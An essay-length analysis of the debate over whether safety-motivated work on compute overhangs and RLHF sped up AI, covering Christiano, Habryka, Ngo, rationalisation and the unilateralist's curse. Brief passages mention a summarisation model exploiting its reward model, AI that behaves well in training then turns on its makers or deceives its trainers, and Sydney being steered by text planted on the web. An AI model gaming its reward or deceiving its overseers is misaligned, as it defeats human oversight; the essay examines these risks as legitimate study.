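| Two doublings a year after an early start, four after a late one | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | More than 3 earlier years |
| Early success attracts money and doubles the speed halfway through | 18 months | 1 year | 6 months | More than 6 earlier years |
| AI-driven research doubles both speeds | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | More than 6 earlier years |
| AI-driven research makes both speeds four doublings a year | 1 year | 1 year | None | No value is enough |

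Another commenter accepted the defender's logic but thought events had made it a poor guide. In this commenter's view, self-improvement through software will probably take over before developers have used up the spare computing power. This seems most likely to happen in the next two or three years, just as investment in hardware is growing fastest. If so, the people who tried to use up the spare computing power chose nearly the worst possible time, although the commenter thought it was too early to be sure.

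The early developers might then have more chips while crossing the dangerous range than the late ones would have had. If they crossed it at six doublings a year, they would spend only eight months there. The world would lose four months inside the range as well as the three years before it.

### The limit that nobody has worked on yet

Ngo's broader complaint is that people chose whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up, then assumed, often without saying so, that something else would hold back progress. People have used the overhang argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public understanding of what AI can do, which leaves very little to slow progress later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit is always whatever safety-minded people haven't yet decided to work on.

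A shortage of American visas for AI researchers might have been one limit, but people concerned about AI safety have worked on easing it. Europe's weakness in AI might have been another, but Ngo has spoken to several people in AI governance who are considering starting a Europe-wide project. Situational Awareness, an investment firm with links to the AI safety community, even invested $400 million to get around an important bottleneck in chip production. One commenter didn't consider the firm part of that community, while another pointed out that its research director used to work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

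Christiano's own figures include a version of this objection in a footnote. He says the average amount of time given back across all forms of progress must be zero, because speeding everything up by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. Suppose one group speeds up algorithms, while four others speed up chips, funding, researcher training and data collection. Each expects shortages in the other four areas to slow progress later, and any one of them might be right if it acted alone. When all five act, the shortages disappear and nobody gets any time back. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to consider what others who find it convincing are doing.

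The defender thought Ngo had misrepresented the history by describing hardware as a fallback for when the other arguments failed. Computing power had been the main concern from the start, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom considered an algorithm overhang possible but perhaps less likely. The correction is fair, so not everyone kept changing the limit to suit a new project, and the evidence about chips and software-only progress bears on the central version of the argument.

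The book also discussed a content overhang, in which AI suddenly becomes clever enough to learn from everything people have written. The defender thinks this mattered little, because even very weak AI could learn from the internet. If so, nobody had to speed up AI progress deliberately to prevent a jump of this kind.

Ngo asked for a written version of the argument that he could respond to, because he worried that different people would defend different versions at different times. The defender didn't know of a great one but recommended Christiano's posts. They thought the lack of good accounts was unfortunate but unsurprising, since these questions are complicated and few people have analysed them publicly.

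### What could refute it

Ngo says the argument is in some sense impossible to refute, because its supporters can always imagine a late start that would have gone worse. One commenter thinks AI is developing gradually partly because it started early, but expects to remain unsure whether this was good until AI is somewhere between human level and superintelligence. That will be too late to help anyone deciding what to work on now.

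But people can test parts of the argument sooner. Its supporters could say in advance which resource will be scarce and how quickly its supply can grow. Anyone who had predicted in 2023 that the biggest technology companies could not increase their spending by more than 30 per cent in 2026 would now have to abandon that version of the argument. Epoch AI also makes a testable claim, as it expects long building times to slow the growth of computing power. If the computing power behind the largest models keeps growing at its old rate for several more years, chips are not the limit that the argument depends on.

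The defender's answer about software-only progress depends on how much AI research slows when it has fewer chips. A company could test this by giving two identical groups of AI agents the same research problems, but giving one group a tenth of the computing power for its experiments. If that group improves AI almost as fast as the other, having fewer chips in the world would do little to slow an explosion, and the defender's answer would fail. If it makes only a tenth of the progress, the answer would look much stronger. This test would itself be capabilities research, so it would be better to start with companies' existing records of how their progress varied with their computing power.

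Researchers could also check whether people make good use of the time near the danger by comparing how many important safety problems people solved, and how many useful rules governments adopted, in each year as AI became more capable. They would need to adjust for the greater number of people working on AI, though Christiano expects capable AI to cause part of that growth. If a year with very capable AI were worth no more than an earlier one, the argument would fail even if the world got back 0.9 days for every day it lost, the highest figure in Christiano's range.

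## What came of training language models on human feedback?

RLHF is a real case to compare with these arguments. People who feared advanced AI developed the technique and wrote down their safety reasons for doing so. Within six years, it was used in what was then the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The technique's developers and their critics have since argued publicly about whether the work made the world safer.

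### How the training works

After pretraining alone, a language model only continues text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because both patterns are common on the internet. Nobody knows how to write rules for a good answer, so developers who use RLHF train the model using people's choices between answers.

The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. They adjust it until its scores predict what people chose. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

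P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, about 73 per cent if A is one point ahead, and about 88 per cent if A is two points ahead.

The developers then train the original model by trial and error. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A person may need a minute to compare two answers, while the reward model can score thousands in that time. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those that people compared.

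Developers often use *supervised fine-tuning* before RLHF, training the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Much of the argument about RLHF is over how much it adds to this simpler step.

### A first step towards supervising cleverer systems

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and explained why he had worked on it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they rated highly. This seemed more practical than writing human values down as a formula.

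He expected problems with the basic version. People often can't tell what an action will lead to, and an AI might behave well during training, then turn on its makers too quickly for them to respond. He hoped to address this with *iterated amplification*, in which a person works with several AI helpers on a question too hard for the person alone, and developers train the next AI on the results. Irving's debate method had the same purpose. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a more capable AI.

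All three methods require an AI that can learn from a limited supply of expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even this was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that came after it. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds. He also thought researchers would learn more about its failures by building it than by arguing about them.

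### From a backflip to ChatGPT

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using a program in place of human judges. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the results that year in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people had compared about 900 pairs of short video clips, without anyone having to define a backflip mathematically.

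Language models took longer. Christiano and Alec Radford, who created the first GPT model, tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't work well enough to be worth scaling up. Irving joined OpenAI around then and later built a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish such a project in the first half of 2018.

After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which published *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* in 2020. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured what happened when a model was optimised too strongly against the reward model. As training went on, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less. The model had learned to write summaries that the reward model overrated, a problem known as *over-optimisation*.

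This measurement impressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually a severe critic of mainstream alignment research. According to a commenter in the discussion of *What just happened?*, he was happy that the team had realised the method would break down under too much pressure and had measured how much. He called this "unprecedented back then" and said it was still rare.

Christiano thought the 2020 work had made the method ready for use in products. Some of his team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort that produced InstructGPT in early 2022. Christiano had left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike had taken over the team.

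Meanwhile John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. As Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers it, Schulman's argument for seeing this as an alignment project was roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Another OpenAI researcher remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad argument. Looking things up makes a model more accurate, but not necessarily more honest.

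OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code, and ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but left out the unreliable browsing. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

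Ngo argues that someone with enough foresight who only wanted to make AI as powerful as possible would have done very similar engineering work. That means the researchers' safety aims had little visible effect on what they built, though it doesn't show what they wanted.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

By 2019, a few people at DeepMind were using RLHF to teach characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions. Irving joined the company and helped start Gopher, its first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that his team trained with RLHF and presented in 2022 as alignment research. Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

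Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". He later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF, because the untrained models "were not that compelling to talk to". Given his initial doubts, DeepMind might have taken much longer to try the method without Irving.

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), described training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that alignment researchers had a good excuse for studying narrow or speculative problems when no capable general-purpose AI was available, but that they should tackle alignment directly now that large language models existed.

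Ngo objects that Anthropic invented an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor this way. However, the description follows from the belief that alignment research needs something to study, and that belief can justify building almost any system if it is accepted without limit.

Anthropic published another paper in 2022 on training a helpful and harmless assistant with RLHF. Ngo says that people concerned about safety were deeply involved in the ChatGPT-like systems that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed that year. These systems therefore don't show how soon a lab without such people would have built one.

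### The small model that beat a large one

OpenAI asked contractors to compare answers from different models, and they preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo cites this result against Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good conversations.

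OpenAI's announcement refers to the 175-billion-parameter model that lost simply as GPT-3. When Ngo quotes the announcement, he adds in brackets that OpenAI had trained this model with supervised fine-tuning, and he cites the first figure in the InstructGPT paper. But the paper's headline comparison is with ordinary GPT-3. The figure uses the fine-tuned model of the same size as the baseline and plots how often raters preferred each model to it.

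InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while ordinary GPT-3 had gone through neither, so the hundredfold difference in size between them doesn't measure how much RLHF added. The figure is more useful because it compares models of equal size. Raters preferred the models with both kinds of training to those with supervised fine-tuning alone, so Ngo is right that RLHF helped.

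Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI evaluator METR, also told Ngo that the result was probably exaggerated because OpenAI had trained the model to please its own raters. OpenAI found that contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which partly answers her objection. Ngo later accepted that correcting for the problem Barnes raised could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. Raters may also prefer a small model that answers the question to a large one that strays off topic, even though the large one knows more.

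### Did RLHF speed up AI?

People who argue about RLHF often conflate whether it sped up AI, whether it made AI safer, and whether working on it was reasonable at the time. Both sides accept that it sped AI up at least slightly, but they disagree about how much.

Christiano argued in January 2023 that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits. He said that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would adopt RLHF anyway if it became more valuable. In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten.

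Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI development equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected them to find out soon in any case, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

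Christiano had seen comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models in which text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, did only modestly better than text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning. These comparisons can't show what a chatbot would have been like without human feedback, because OpenAI used human feedback to train both models, in different ways. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the fine-tuning for text-davinci-002 used answers that human reviewers had rated highly. OpenAI may also have given the two models different pretraining data.

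Habryka found more support in Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023. Sydney was often hostile to users, and the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka thought, RLHF made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. Ngo also treats Sydney as evidence that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use. But Branwen was guessing about the training, and Sydney had another weakness in that users could influence what it said by putting text on the web for it to find.

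The two men's views moved closer once they agreed on what they were counting. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies, at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought this could vary by about half depending on market conditions and new products. He attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products like ChatGPT. His $10 billion was then 8 to 20 per cent of the variation due to products.

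Christiano first objected that if one product had such a large effect, the effects of everything else would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He then noticed a flaw in this objection. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, many cancel out, so the total typically varies by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. Many events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect.

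He was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent, and guessed that its release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards building AGI and ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse. After seeing the estimate of 100 million users, he raised his assessment of ChatGPT's impact by half.

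These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the effect, or at least four to eight weeks on his first estimate. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own work over four years. The two therefore disagree less than their figures suggest, but they still disagree about how much RLHF contributed and how soon others would have used it.

Christiano thought Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good without him, since Schulman wanted to make useful products and already specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted examples of teams elsewhere that had adopted the method without Christiano's influence. DeepMind's Sparrow would probably not have satisfied him, because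 Irving, who worked on it, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI.

The record is good evidence that RLHF helped turn language models into a popular product, and that this attracted money and competitors. It doesn't show whether this sped up AI development by days or by months, because that depends on what everyone else would have done otherwise.

### Did it make AI safer?

Training language models on human feedback worked for ordinary use. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, and OpenAI found it more truthful and less likely to produce toxic text. Earlier models had failed to do what people wanted in these ways, and Christiano counts fixing those failures as a benefit.

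Whether RLHF helps with systems that people can't check is a separate question. In the 2020 summarization work, a model's score kept improving while its summaries got worse. Researchers discovered this only because people could read and judge the summaries. If the model had been writing a plan to control a superintelligence, the raters might have kept approving its work as it got worse.

Critics also argue that RLHF hides deeper problems by removing behaviour that looks bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately give a model weak supervisors and ask stronger ones to check its answers. He thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of an AI fooling its supervisors. He also doubts that leaving superficial faults in place would have forced companies to look for deep solutions, because they would have found another quick fix.

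This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF prevents research into deeper problems. But the case for working on RLHF early depended on what that work would make possible later. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the promised next step in supervising AI "never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled work of this kind at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. Anthropic increasingly replaced human raters with AI ones, starting with a method called constitutional AI. Ngo doubts that Anthropic can now reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

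Christiano acknowledged part of this problem in his exchange with Habryka. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but the models had to be roughly 100 times bigger. He considers this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact. He could have waited until others developed RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with small models.

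For example, if RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, and debate could not work on the models available in those two years, then the early start did little for debate. It still had other benefits, such as practical experience and a better idea of which problems RLHF leaves unsolved. That experience better prepared the researchers who later used it, but this benefit is smaller than the one he had planned for.

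Marks still thinks the wider record is much better than Ngo allows, because today's models could have been far more dangerous. He says he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he should change what he works on if those choices made things worse. He considers whether they did the deciding question, and he thinks Ngo has counted the harm without seriously examining the benefits.

Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than people expected, but thinks most of this was luck. That view has some merit. RLHF may well have made models less willing to cause damage, but Marks himself thinks the choice of language models probably deserves much of the credit. Developers could instead have trained the same models to imitate considerate people, and nobody knows how safe those models would have been.

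The evidence supports the claim that RLHF made present systems better behaved than models with no such training. It doesn't yet show that working on RLHF early made people better at controlling much more powerful systems.

### Was it a reasonable bet?

It is fair to judge Christiano's bet by what he could have known at the time, since a reasonable bet can still turn out badly. In 2017 many experts doubted that AI could learn from a practical amount of human feedback. Showing that it could took few resources and removed an objection to several more ambitious plans. The demonstration, a robot that did backflips, had no immediate commercial use.

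Christiano admitted that if the whole approach of training AI on human judgements cannot work for dangerous systems, most of the benefits he listed aren't real. He didn't find the arguments for this convincing. He thought they showed that an AI might learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions, but didn't justify being 90 per cent sure of it rather than 50. Someone who was 90 per cent sure would have had good reason to turn the project down.

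The risk of commercial success became easier to foresee as the work moved into products. Habryka says he had spent two years warning people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembers it, Christiano had replied that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF. That was a sensible reason for doubt, but a weak one, because the method's inventors had only recently shown that it worked with language models.

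Another commenter argued that the work could not have been good, because Christiano's contribution made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right about the logic, but the benefit of getting something sooner depends on how much use people make of the extra time.

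He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and voters would resist new ones. The comparison works if better-behaved AI is mostly a benefit in itself, but less well if, as Habryka believes, companies needed AI to behave well before they could invest heavily in something dangerous.

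Ngo had been inclined to say that the project went badly in a predictable way, but Yudkowsky's praise for the 2020 paper moved him a bit towards thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time". Yudkowsky was praising a careful measurement, though, and there is no sign that he was endorsing RLHF as a plan for alignment. Ngo still distrusts Christiano's retrospective because it didn't discuss the InstructGPT results, which seemed to contradict it.

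The main researchers have said less about this than their critics would like. Ngo thinks the closest Irving has come to a retrospective is a post about joining the British government's AI Security Institute. Irving wrote there that the arguments for technical safety work inside AI companies were correct in many cases, but that he "found them uneasy to live in day to day". In 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. Ngo said he was sad and disappointed in a response to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*.

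The bet looks much better for the 2017 work than for the 2021 work. The early experiments answered an open scientific question with little downside. By the time of InstructGPT and WebGPT, researchers knew the method worked, and OpenAI had models to sell. Any further project needed its own safety argument, and the claim that browsing would make models more honest was a poor one.

Christiano thinks the strongest case against his colleagues is about their part in training large language models, not RLHF, but the two are hard to separate. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. Irving recalled that when his team struggled to get models to follow instructions, they decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI.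 But the research Christiano had helped start gave his colleagues a safety reason to build bigger models, and he could not stop them from using it.

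## Why is it easy to reach the conclusion one wants?

Christiano's work gave his colleagues a safety argument for building bigger models, although he opposed building them. An argument that others can reuse so easily deserves extra suspicion. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, a November 2025 post on his website, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests judging a style of reasoning by how hard it is to use in defence of a conclusion someone has already chosen. He compares this to falsifiability in science. If people can use a style of argument to defend any plan, it gives no reason to prefer one plan to another.

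Suppose one capability project in five makes the world safer. If supporters can find a persuasive safety argument for 90 per cent of the good projects and 80 per cent of the bad ones, hearing such an argument should raise your confidence that a project is good from 20 per cent to only about 22 per cent. If they could find one for just 10 per cent of the bad projects, your confidence should rise to about 69 per cent, even if the argument sounded no better.

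Buterin thinks appeals to inevitability are especially easy to abuse, because people can say of almost any technology others want to build that it is coming anyway and they may as well help. He has similar doubts about arguments that rest on enormous benefits in the distant future, since nobody can check them for a long time. He is also wary of people who want power now so that they can do good with it later, and of people who stay in a harmful organisation hoping to improve it from within, because good and bad people say much the same things in these situations.

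One of his remedies is to adopt fixed rules. Someone who has decided never to deceive the public doesn't have to talk themselves out of it each time deception looks useful. His other remedy is to avoid situations that distort judgement, such as investments, jobs and social circles that make one answer much more comfortable than another. He advises people who want to help with AI safety not to work for a company that is speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI, and not to live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

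### Believing one's own excuses

*Rationalisation* means inventing reasons for something one has already done or decided to do. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) is mainly interested in people who then change their own beliefs and desires to fit those reasons. An engineer might join an AI company because the work is exciting, tell worried friends that it will help safety, and a year later be planning a career around that claim. Cushman finds other cases easier to explain. Someone who notices they are blushing and decides they must be in love is only guessing at a cause, and someone who says they ate the last cookie so that nobody else would feel awkward wants to look better.

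Cushman thinks rationalisation can be useful. Habits and instincts may reflect things a person has learned but can't state, and inventing a reason can make that knowledge available to conscious thought. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) replies that he goes too far in treating rationalisations as mostly right on average, because their usefulness depends on the subject. AI strategy seems a particularly bad subject for them. People have long experience of growling dogs, so a sudden urge to back away from one probably contains some wisdom, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

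Other psychologists think rationalisation is less common than it looks. Dahl and Waltzer (2020), in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, point out that if everyone rationalised all the time, there would be little point in giving each other reasons. They think it happens mainly when people choose between options that seem about equally good. That is not very reassuring here, because it is often hard to tell whether a capability project with large, uncertain benefits and harms is a good one.

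In the comments on *What just happened?*, a member of the Prague group that kept its ideas about language models to itself said he thinks AI researchers come to do dangerous work because their beliefs gradually shift until it seems harmless or even helpful. Hardly any of them, in his view, decide to help kill everyone for a lot of money. He doesn't think intelligence protects people from this, because it also makes their justifications cleverer.

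Pay and status can bias beliefs in this direction, and so can enjoying the work. Another commenter remembers Dario Amodei staying up late to code when he first became excited about machine learning, and saying he might be really good at it. The commenter finds this a more believable motive than complicated altruistic reasoning about overhangs. Someone else points out that many people who worry about AI once hoped superintelligence would cure death and still tend to get excited about new capabilities.

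A person who enjoys their work can still be right about its effects. But when someone has a motive to believe an argument, their belief is weaker evidence that it is true.

### Choosing what would have happened otherwise

Ngo thinks the choice of counterfactual gives people most of the freedom they need to reach the conclusion they want. There are many ways the past could have gone and the future could go, so a researcher can usually find one that makes a favourite project look good by comparison. For example, someone who wants to build better coding agents can imagine that a careless rival would otherwise build them first. If the rival turns out to be careful, they can imagine a dictatorship doing it instead. They are less likely to imagine that their own refusal would persuade colleagues to wait.

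Suppose there are ten equally plausible alternatives to a project, and the project does 3 units of good compared with four of them and 4 units of harm compared with the other six. On average, it does 1.2 units of net harm. A supporter can still describe any of the four alternatives that make the project look good, in realistic detail and without saying anything false.

People can also apply a counterfactual to only the benefits or only the harms, which a commenter likened to fraud. Suppose a project would bring 10 units of benefit and 12 of harm, and there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else would otherwise do the same thing at the same time. The table shows four ways to count its effects.

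| What gets discounted | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Benefit and harm | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Only the harm | 10 | 1.2 | +8.8 |
| Only the benefit | 1 | 12 | −11 |

When people discount a project's harms and benefits equally, "someone else would do it" makes a harmful project less harmful but can't make it good. A critic who discounts only the benefits gets an answer just as misleading as someone who discounts only the harms.

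It is sometimes fair to discount the harms of advancing a capability more than the benefits. If a rival is about to release the same capability without the auditing tools that a more careful team would include, the careful team could take credit for the tools and treat most of the harm as inevitable. But it would need evidence about that particular rival, not just a general belief that AI is coming.

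Marks notes that people find it easier to see the effects of doing something than of not doing it. A researcher who built a popular tool can point to its users, but one who kept a dangerous idea private can't show that this prevented an accident. Assessments of past projects therefore tend to favour action, especially action that gave somebody more power to act again.

### Help for the work that helps

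Defenders of a capability project usually say it will help other work that will help alignment, rather than solve alignment by itself. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo gave a deliberately simplified history of how this reasoning grew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano before he joined OpenAI, worked directly on the hard parts of alignment. Christiano's RLHF research was supposed to support that work, and Amodei's scaling of language models was supposed to support research like Christiano's. By the end, people treated Amodei as a central example of someone who cared about alignment, which Ngo thinks helped Amodei build Anthropic.

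The argument needs several claims to be true, so each extra step weakens it. But the larger models are more capable immediately, whether or not the later steps happen.

Some chains of argument never reach the hard problems. Someone could say that larger models are good because they help feedback research, that feedback research is good because it leads to products that fund a safety-minded company, and that the company is good because it can afford larger models. Ngo doesn't claim that any particular person has endorsed this circular argument, but he thinks the alignment community could no longer tell circular arguments from sound ones because it called every step "alignment research".

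Indirect help can be real. People who make microscopes help biologists, who help doctors, who help some patients get better. A defender of a capability project should likewise be able to name the alignment problem it will eventually help solve and the people who will work on that problem once they have what they need.

Another commenter thought critics were too quick to see bad faith when someone moves from one argument to another. Preventing an overhang, buying time for alignment research and advancing alignment faster than capabilities are closely connected, so someone explaining them honestly will often move between them. This is a reasonable defence, but connected arguments are easy to count twice. If faster work today gives researchers an extra year with nearly dangerous AI, that year is the benefit of avoiding the overhang. A defender who then lists "more time for alignment research"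 as a separate benefit is probably counting the same year twice.

### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and writer in the effective altruism movement, described another warning sign in *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (2016). He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he answers that giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, he settled on the opera first and looked for a new reason when she rejected the old one.

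If the rankings of 100 projects by commercial value and by safety were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that the same project came top of both. The rankings are related, because customers value some kinds of safety, so a project that does well on one may well do better than average on the other. But it is a much stronger claim that the most exciting and profitable project is also the best for safety.

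Two groups of people worried about AI held nearly opposite beliefs about neural networks, yet both concluded that they should build AGI. Ngo describes the two groups, whose views Christiano argued against. The first thought researchers could do little useful alignment work until they knew what powerful AI looked like, and Amodei and Irving gave similar reasons for scaling up language models. The second thought nobody could align an AGI built by ordinary deep learning, and Ngo understands that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this belief to justify trying to build a different kind of AGI itself.

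If both groups believed that somebody would soon build AGI, and that only an aligned AGI could protect the world from unaligned ones, they could reasonably have reached the same conclusion by different routes. But then their views about neural networks contributed little to that conclusion, and the assumptions they shared needed most of the scrutiny.

### When everyone is honest

Even if nobody rationalises, a community of well-meaning people can carry out too many harmful projects. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. The members judge a project's value separately and make honest mistakes, so a harmful project goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value by enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this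 the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does slightly more harm than good. Each person's estimate is correct on average but contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A person favours the project if their estimate is above zero, which requires an upward error of more than half a standard deviation and has a chance of about 31 per cent. If n people judge independently, the chance that at least one favours the project is 1 − 0.69ⁿ.

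| Independent judges | Chance that at least one wrongly favours the project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 97.5% |

When ten people judge an action whose real value is −1, the most favourable estimate is on average about +2. The person who goes ahead may therefore be sincere and fairly confident, and an outsider who looked only at that person's honesty would find nothing wrong.

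Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks. If the ten judges averaged their estimates before deciding, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall to about 6 per cent. If they couldn't talk to each other, each could go ahead only if their own estimate was above about +2.6, which would reduce the group's risk to the 31 per cent of a single judge.

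Researchers who read the same forums and talk to the same friends are not independent judges. If all ten made exactly the same error, the risk would be only 31 per cent, but averaging their estimates would not reduce it. Even a large community of worried researchers may therefore need to consult people who don't share its assumptions.

The curse also explains why secrecy is so difficult, since any one person who knows a secret can publish it. A commenter on *What just happened?* says he was among the main people who urged EleutherAI, a group that developed open language models, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting widely. He isn't sure this made any difference, or that he would do it again.

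Letting anyone veto a project would create the opposite problem. If the project's true value were +1, there would be a 97.5 per cent chance that at least one of ten honest judges would block it. So the curse is a reason to decide together rather than to give the most worried person the final say.

### Can anyone do without counterfactuals?

When an argument depends on counterfactuals nobody can evaluate, Ngo wants the norm to be that people treat it as rationalisation unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. For instance, others might be confident that this person would report their employer's bad behaviour or publicly criticise a boss's harmful research plan.

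A commenter named Lukas agreed that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard and that rationalisation is probably not rare, but wrote, "I don't see a great alternative". He would rather have people earnestly try to work out what their actions might lead to, even if some of them fool themselves. He thinks norms strict enough to keep out all rationalised work would demand far too much conformity and exclude too many strategies that might do good.

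Ngo answered that capabilities researchers often say something similar. They admit that AGI could be dangerous, say they don't see how they can help, and go back to what they were doing. He thinks alignment researchers should find an alternative, or do nothing, instead of supporting a field that can't reliably steer towards good outcomes. Lukas rejected the comparison because he thinks the field's valuable work outweighs its harm by a good margin.

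Lukas is right that nobody can avoid counterfactuals completely. Someone who turns down a job at an AI company is also assuming something about who will take it. Ngo's exception for people of proven integrity also has a weakness, since the unilateralist's curse affects honest people. But people can still give a counterfactual less weight when it is harder to check. People can investigate a claim that a named competitor will release the same method within three months, and everyone will soon know whether it was right. A claim about how the whole AI race would have gone without one company is much harder to test.

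Ngo also suggests that people should act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, because others may copy them and those who share their worries may reason the same way. He thinks anyone who did this would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys".

But the same principle can support the opposite conclusion. Another commenter imagined everyone worried about AI refusing to work on it, which would leave the technology to people who didn't care about the danger. Lukas or another of Ngo's readers might see that as choosing for the whole group, and conclude that the group should take part. The principle helps people notice that their choices add up, but they still have to imagine what would happen if everyone chose differently.

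A reader of Ngo's essay offered a simpler explanation for most of this dispute, which is that people sincerely disagree. People who expect AI to do nearly all the alignment research have less reason to regret making AI more capable. So do people who care more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about improving the odds of survival. Someone else noted that many people who worry about AI also want it to cure cancer and end poverty, and are willing to accept some risk for that. Critics who share none of these views may mistake them for excuses.

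### The same suspicion for theorists and campaigners

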